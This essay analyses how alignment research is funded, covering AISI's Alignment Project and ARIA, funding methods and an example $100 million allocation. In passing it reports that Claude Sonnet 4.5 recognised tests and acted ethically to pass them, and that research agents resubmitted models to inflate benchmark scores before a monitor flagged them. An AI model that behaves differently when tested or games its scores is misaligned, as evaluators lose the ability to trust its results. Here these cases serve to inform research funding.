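AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). ARIA was also a partner. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and by February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

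The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If the £27 million were split equally, each project would get £450,000. The projects are much more varied than ARIA's. For example, two economists are studying how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, and two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

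AISI's document for applicants, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), describes the selection process. AISI researchers first judged short outlines on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. Each shortlisted applicant then typically had three weeks to improve the proposal with help from one of these researchers, called a research sponsor. A separate panel assessed the final versions, and a board made the decisions. Sponsors could not sit on the panel, because AISI worried that they would favour the proposals they had worked on.

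AISI used expert review, but its staff made most of the cuts. They removed about 700 applications at the shortlisting stage, while the panel and board removed 41. The timetable allowed eight days between the deadline for outlines and the first results, so staff can't have spent long on each one. An unusual idea was therefore much more likely to be rejected by staff after a quick reading than by experts after careful review.

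AISI also required a proposal to pass all five criteria, so a brilliant idea that looked barely feasible should fail even if one reviewer loved it. ARIA's director could have funded such an idea. AISI's rule probably prevents more wasted grants, but it could also exclude some valuable long shots.

Independent review did not remove every conflict of interest. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, won a grant to develop a system called Scientist AI. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and was the scientific director of Safeguarded AI. AISI said it would take conflicts into account, and nothing suggests he influenced the award. But AISI has not said what part the board played in choosing projects. AI companies also pay for some of the research, and a few of the results could embarrass them.

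### Ending grants and ending the fund

The Alignment Project has no published rule for stopping research that looks unpromising. AISI pays grantees each month for work they have already done, after they report on milestones. If a team can't complete its project, the funders hold a review and may end the grant or ask for part of the money back. These terms don't protect the funders from paying for a completed method that nobody needs.

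Short grants can partly replace a stopping rule. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the program in general. ARIA's single £18 million grant would have run for two years. If better AI models make an AISI project pointless, the project will soon end anyway, and in most cases the loss is at most about £1 million. But few researchers can hire someone, try a risky idea and recover from a failure within six months, so the shortest grants favour work that a team already knows how to do.

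In February 2026 the government promised that a second round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's website, now describes applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The website gives no reason, so researchers who were preparing for the second round have less explanation than ARIA's applicants got. The fund has made 60 grants in one round, and outsiders can't tell whether the quality of those projects had anything to do with its ending.

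Neither agency seems to have published an evaluation. ARIA has described activity, such as HASH's interviews, but its main theoretical and software results are still to come. AISI requires a final report from every grantee, and the shortest projects should have finished by now. If AISI publishes those reports, outsiders could compare the winners with the 41 shortlisted teams that were not funded. The comparison would not show whether ARIA's or AISI's method is better, because ARIA funded parts of one system and AISI funded 60 separate ideas.

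## Which of these methods suit alignment research?

ARIA and AISI both changed their plans before anyone could judge the research they had paid for. A funder that can't wait for those results can still check whether alignment research meets each funding method's requirements. For example, DARPA's method requires someone who will use the result, and IARPA's requires a test that tracks the real goal. Research on today's AI models meets most of these requirements at least partly, but research on systems that don't exist yet meets very few, so a funder probably needs different methods for the two.

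### Someone waiting for the result

DARPA and ARPA-E design their programs so that the results can be handed over to the armed forces or to companies and investors. Some alignment research also has a user ready for its results. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour was unexpectedly 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and took the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, a technique known as steering, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Anthropic was about to release the model, so it could use that result immediately.

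It also paid for the work, as companies usually will when they want a result. A philanthropic funder adds more when the user is an outside evaluator or a government body. Even then, the user's needs depend on how close the danger is. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, started a team at AISI to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. AISI later split the team up. Irving explains in *Reflections on AISI* that overseeing risks already present is different work from overseeing risks that have yet to appear.

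A modified version of DARPA's approach therefore suits work on present risks. A grantmaker can ask each applicant to name a team at an evaluator, agency or company that has said in writing which result it would use. Nobody can write such a statement for theoretical work on future systems. A funder that required one anyway would mostly pay for research that companies would have funded.

### A test that tracks the goal

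IARPA's targets, ARPA-E's go/no-go milestones and any down-selection need a score that improves only when the research gets closer to its goal. A misalignment rate can fall without that progress. A funder paying for a low rate would have paid in full for Sonnet 4.5's 0%, whether or not the model was better aligned.

General progress in AI also raises many safety scores. *Safetywashing* (2024), a review of safety benchmarks across dozens of models, reports that many of the benchmarks correlate strongly with a model's general ability and with the computing power used to train it. Suppose a team promises to raise a score from 60% to 80% in two years, and new models would have reached 75% without its help. If the team reached 80%, it would meet its milestone but would have contributed only a quarter of the gain. The funder should compare the team's model with one from the same time built without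 the team's methods, much as IARPA compared its teams with a control group.

Researchers can mislead themselves in the same way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break the activity inside a model into many separate features, hoping each would match a concept people can understand. The team judged its tools by how accurately a few features could reconstruct the original activity. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a given score meant for understanding a model, and it now thinks this measure slowed its progress considerably. It has switched to *proxy tasks*, tasks on current models that stand in for the real aim, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. Proxy tasks can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now",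 which would score perfectly but miss strategic deception.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give the best evidence that a careful test can work. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as flattering users or inventing facts. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, combined so that a method scored nothing unless it improved all of them. The leading method for every failure also improved a further benchmark that the agents never saw. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains didn't carry over.

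IARPA's method therefore suits research on failures that researchers already know how to measure, as long as an independent group keeps some of the tests hidden. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Measured targets don't work for that research because nobody can write a benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed.

### Failure that shows in time

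Paying in stages works only if funders learn of problems before the next payment is due. Two teams have publicly explained why they dropped a research agenda, and one took much longer than the other to drop it.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on kinds of jailbreak (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. They expected probes built on a few sparse autoencoder features to do better on these, because such probes should rely less on coincidences in the data. Those probes did worse than plain ones trained on the model's raw activity. The team found this disheartening but not enough on its own to change course. It lowered the priority because other groups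 had also reported failures on other tasks, and because most of the successes came from contrived settings.

If a funder had made that one test a milestone, the team could reasonably have disputed the result. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not have beaten a plain probe on this task, so it was a mistake to judge the tool by the result.

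The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took longer. It began a new, engineering-heavy research push in 2017 and announced in December 2020 that the push had "largely failed" (MIRI 2024). By this it meant that its two leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in the work to focus on it. No experiment had settled the matter. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and in 2023 put policy and communications ahead of research. One colleague, Lisa, disagreed and recorded her view that research was still what MIRI did best.

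Both teams decided on their own to stop, and their leaders could change the agenda and keep the organisation, which a team on a single-project grant usually can't do. The teams are probably also unusual in announcing the change. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanked the team because "most people pivot quietly".

Paying in stages also suits experimental alignment research, but the funder should let a team drop its method and keep its funding, as focused research organisations can. Researchers at Google DeepMind spend about two weeks on open-ended exploration before they look for a task to check it against. No grantmaker could run a pilot that cheaply, but a funder can get much of the benefit by choosing teams that already work this way.

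Short stages don't suit theory. A commenter on MIRI's update argued that conceptual progress often looks to outsiders like one person doing something odd until the finished idea makes sense to everyone, and cited Newton, Darwin and Einstein. This doesn't help a grantmaker much, because people whose ideas came to nothing also looked odd to outsiders.

### People able to judge

Peer review, the S-process and forecasting all need people who can tell a good proposal from a bad one. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research, and 53 took part. The participants scored each area from 1 to 5 on its importance and on whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores.

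Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, with three people each giving it the top importance score of 5. If a fourth person had given it a 3, it would have fallen to joint fourth. This is another example of the optimiser's curse, so a funder shouldn't put much weight on the exact order.

The pattern of disagreement is more useful. Respondents agreed closely about monitoring AI agents and about methods of evaluation. They disagreed most about building verifiable AI systems, and next about analysing the features and circuits inside models, which is the core of mechanistic interpretability. The seven scores for the importance of that work had a variance of 2.95. Scores spread evenly from 1 to 5 would have a variance of 2, so the experts' scores must have leaned towards the two ends. Few of them can have felt the mild approval that their average of 3.43 suggests.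 Respondents also agreed closely on the value of testing interpretability methods, so people who disagree about the research mostly want its methods tested.

A larger pool of reviewers would bring in people who don't know the field's arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The experts fell into two camps, one viewing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they can't. Reviewers who have never heard of instrumental convergence can still spot flaws in an experiment's design, but they may not see why the experiment is worth running.

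Ranking proposals by average score therefore doesn't suit the contested areas. General machine learning reviewers can screen out proposals with unsound methods, and specialists can champion proposals from the rest. A lottery is easier to apply to alignment research than a ranking, because reviewers only have to agree on which proposals are good enough to enter.

### Bets that fail together

A portfolio of small grants protects a funder only if the projects can fail independently. Several groups got disappointing results from sparse autoencoders at about the same time, on tasks as different as detecting harmful requests and making a model forget information. A critic commenting on the DeepMind post complained that interpretability had been "so dominant for years". A funder who had backed ten of those groups in 2024 would have been making something close to a single large bet.

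Funders also have few distinct approaches to fund. The same commenter on MIRI's update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar backgrounds. About 125 alignment researchers answered the survey described in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. The longer account, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reports that they generally didn't think current agendas covered the range of plausible approaches.

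AI agents that do research could make this worse. Chen and colleagues' agents chose their own methods, but 98% of their methods for flattery used one basic approach and 95% of those for power-seeking used another, both already prominent in the literature. In two extra runs, an AI judge rejected ideas that weren't novel enough. The resulting methods did as well or better on the benchmarks, but in open-ended audits the one for power-seeking did much better and the one for flattery did worse. Two runs are too few to show that variety improves results, though they suggest it needn't make them much worse.

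Spreading money across many small projects therefore suits alignment research only if the funder records what each project assumes. Without that record, fifty grants may offer little more protection than five.

### Donors who disagree

Regranting and the S-process help a rejected team most when another evaluator sees the field differently and has separate money. The main alignment funders often share donors, and their evaluators may share a viewpoint. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) discusses a citation analysis by Roytburg and Miller. They found that researchers who want AI to act with good social judgement and those who want to prevent an AI takeover mostly cite their own group. An evaluator from either group is therefore likely to know little of the other's work, though the finding doesn't prove that the groups' aims conflict.

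Both methods can be used unchanged in alignment research, since they need only a few willing people with budgets. How much they add depends on who those people are. A new donor would probably do more good by hiring evaluators whom existing funders don't already consult than by adding money to a pool that the same people advise.

### Side effects and deadlines

A wasted energy grant costs only money, but a safety grant can also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. One of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents worried about this in the top-ranked area, because methods that forecast new abilities may also help companies build them.

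This is a problem for methods that rely on champions. Suppose six evaluators assess a project that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly thinking it excellent. If one champion is enough to get a project funded, this one has a 26% chance of getting money. A funder that uses champions should therefore let evaluators block a grant on grounds of harm. It should probably require two evaluators to agree, or people will use the veto on projects they merely dislike.

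Deadlines also matter more in alignment than in most research. MIRI moved towards policy partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and because it doubted that research would produce results in time. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that will be useful in two to five.

But the same team says that for certain problems, today's models offer such poor proxy tasks that it is usually best to wait for more capable ones. So even though the work is urgent, a funder should keep some money for experiments that nobody can run yet. It should start funding theory early, because theory takes years and doesn't need a stronger model.

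### Cheap experiments and scarce judgement

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which people proposed something, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher cost $150. Excluding chip rental, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

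The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, when Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas, those runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

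A grant that pays three people for two years to reduce a known, measurable failure now looks like poor value. The money would do more if it paid people to discover new failures and build tests for them, which Chen and colleagues leave to humans. Someone also has to check the agents. A monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. Agents that tried harder to hide their cheating would need closer monitoring.

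Not all experiments will become this cheap. Each of these took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, but failures that appear only when an AI system works on its own for days will cost far more to study. Short experiments will likely worsen grantmakers' existing shortage of time by giving them many more results to judge.

### Managers, small bets and patience

The argument for strong managers who can stop projects is that researchers easily fool themselves. Nanda (2025), who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for tying research to tasks that show whether it works. A manager who had insisted on comparing sparse autoencoders with plain probes at the start of 2024 might have saved several groups a year of work. But that manager would have come from the same field, where enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders was high at the time. A funder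 relying on managers should hire at least two who disagree about which agendas are promising.

Supporters of many small grants reply that nobody knows which agenda is right, so the field needs more people starting from different assumptions. This argument is only partly persuasive, because the funded projects share assumptions and small grants use up staff time.

Others want long, patient support for a few people. Richard Ngo, commenting on the DeepMind post, wrote that for the most important breakthroughs it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. One reply was that most progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks such work can reduce the risk should lean towards it. Another was that open-ended curiosity also drove AI research and so helped create the danger. The Howard Hughes results support patient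 funding, but the institute chose biologists with long records of success, which few alignment researchers have.

Much of the disagreement is about whether methods that work on today's models will still work on much stronger ones. If they will, managers with good tests should get most of the money, but otherwise those tests are measuring the wrong thing and patient funding is more promising. A funder can't settle this question, but it can use each approach where its conditions hold.

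### Dividing $100 million

Suppose a new foundation has $100 million for alignment research over four years, not counting its own staff costs. It could divide the money like this.

| Use | Amount | Supported by evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 one-year pilots at $400,000 each | $20M | Small first payments limit losses when the pilot is informative | The number and size of the pilots |
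| Up to 10 continuations at $3M each, over two years | $30M | Grantmakers predict poorly, so results should guide the larger sums | That one year is long enough to learn something |
| 10 theorists at $2M each, over four years | $20M | Patient funding went with more top papers in biology | That alignment theory resembles biology |
| An independent group that builds and hides tests | $15M | Hidden tests caught weaknesses in TrojAI that the official score had missed | The amount |
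| A reserve | $15M | ARIA gained by keeping money uncommitted while AI improved | The amount, and the triggers for spending it |

**Choosing the pilots.** Grantmakers pick 40 pilots, each with a named champion, and draw the other 10 by lot from the proposals that reviewers thought good enough. Evidence that reviewers can't rank middling proposals supports the lottery. Reserving a fifth of the places is a judgement, and the foundation will need several rounds to compare the two groups reliably, because ten projects are too few.

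**Shared assumptions.** Before paying, the grantmaker writes down what must be true for each project to matter. A few claims would probably recur:

- A model's goals show up in its internal activity in a form that researchers can read.
- Methods that work on today's models will work on much stronger ones.
- Models behave in tests as they do in use.

No more than five of the ten continuations may depend on the same claim. Suppose each continuation has a 10% chance of success overall, and each claim has an even chance of being true. The chance of at least one success is then 45% if all ten depend on one claim, and 56% if they are split evenly between two unrelated claims. The arithmetic supports a cap, but the even odds and the limit of five are guesses. Most experimental work will depend on the claim that methods carry over to stronger models, so the foundation should also choose theorists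 whose work doesn't.

**Stopping rules.** Each pilot team and its grantmaker agree on the simplest existing method that might do the same job, such as just asking the model or reading its written reasoning. They also agree on three tests, one of which the testing group keeps hidden. The project continues only if the new method beats the simple one on at least two tests. Suppose 8 of the 50 methods are good and pass any one test 80% of the time, while the poor ones pass 20% of the time. With a single test, about six good methods and eight poor ones would pass. Requiring two passes out of three would let through about seven good methods and four poor ones, if the tests are independent. That leaves about 11 candidates for ten places, and the cap on shared assumptions can help decide between them. DeepMind's experience supports using several tests, but the pass mark is a judgement. If only six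 pilots deserve to continue, the foundation should fund six and put the remaining money in the reserve.

The theorists face no test for two years. Each then writes down whether they would start the same project again, which is close to the question MIRI's leaders asked themselves. Two outsiders read the answer, one who shares the project's assumptions and one who doesn't, and the foundation stops the grant only if both advise it. This process relies entirely on judgement, because nobody has shown how to tell early that theoretical work is failing.

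Five million dollars of the reserve is for winding down projects. Of this, $4 million gives 40 stopped pilots three months' funding each, and $1 million helps any continuation that closes early. The other $10 million is for events that the foundation names at the start. If the methods of two funded projects fail on a stronger model, the money goes to work that doesn't rely on today's methods. If AI companies' shares collapse and other donors cut back, it goes to good organisations that have lost their funding. The foundation should keep this $10 million out of AI shares and spend whatever remains by the end of the third year.

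If each of the 50 pilots takes a week to investigate, four grantmakers would need about three months. A foundation with only one or two grantmakers should run 20 larger pilots. One that expects transformative AI within two years should drop the four-year theory grants and move most of that $20 million into tests and continuations.
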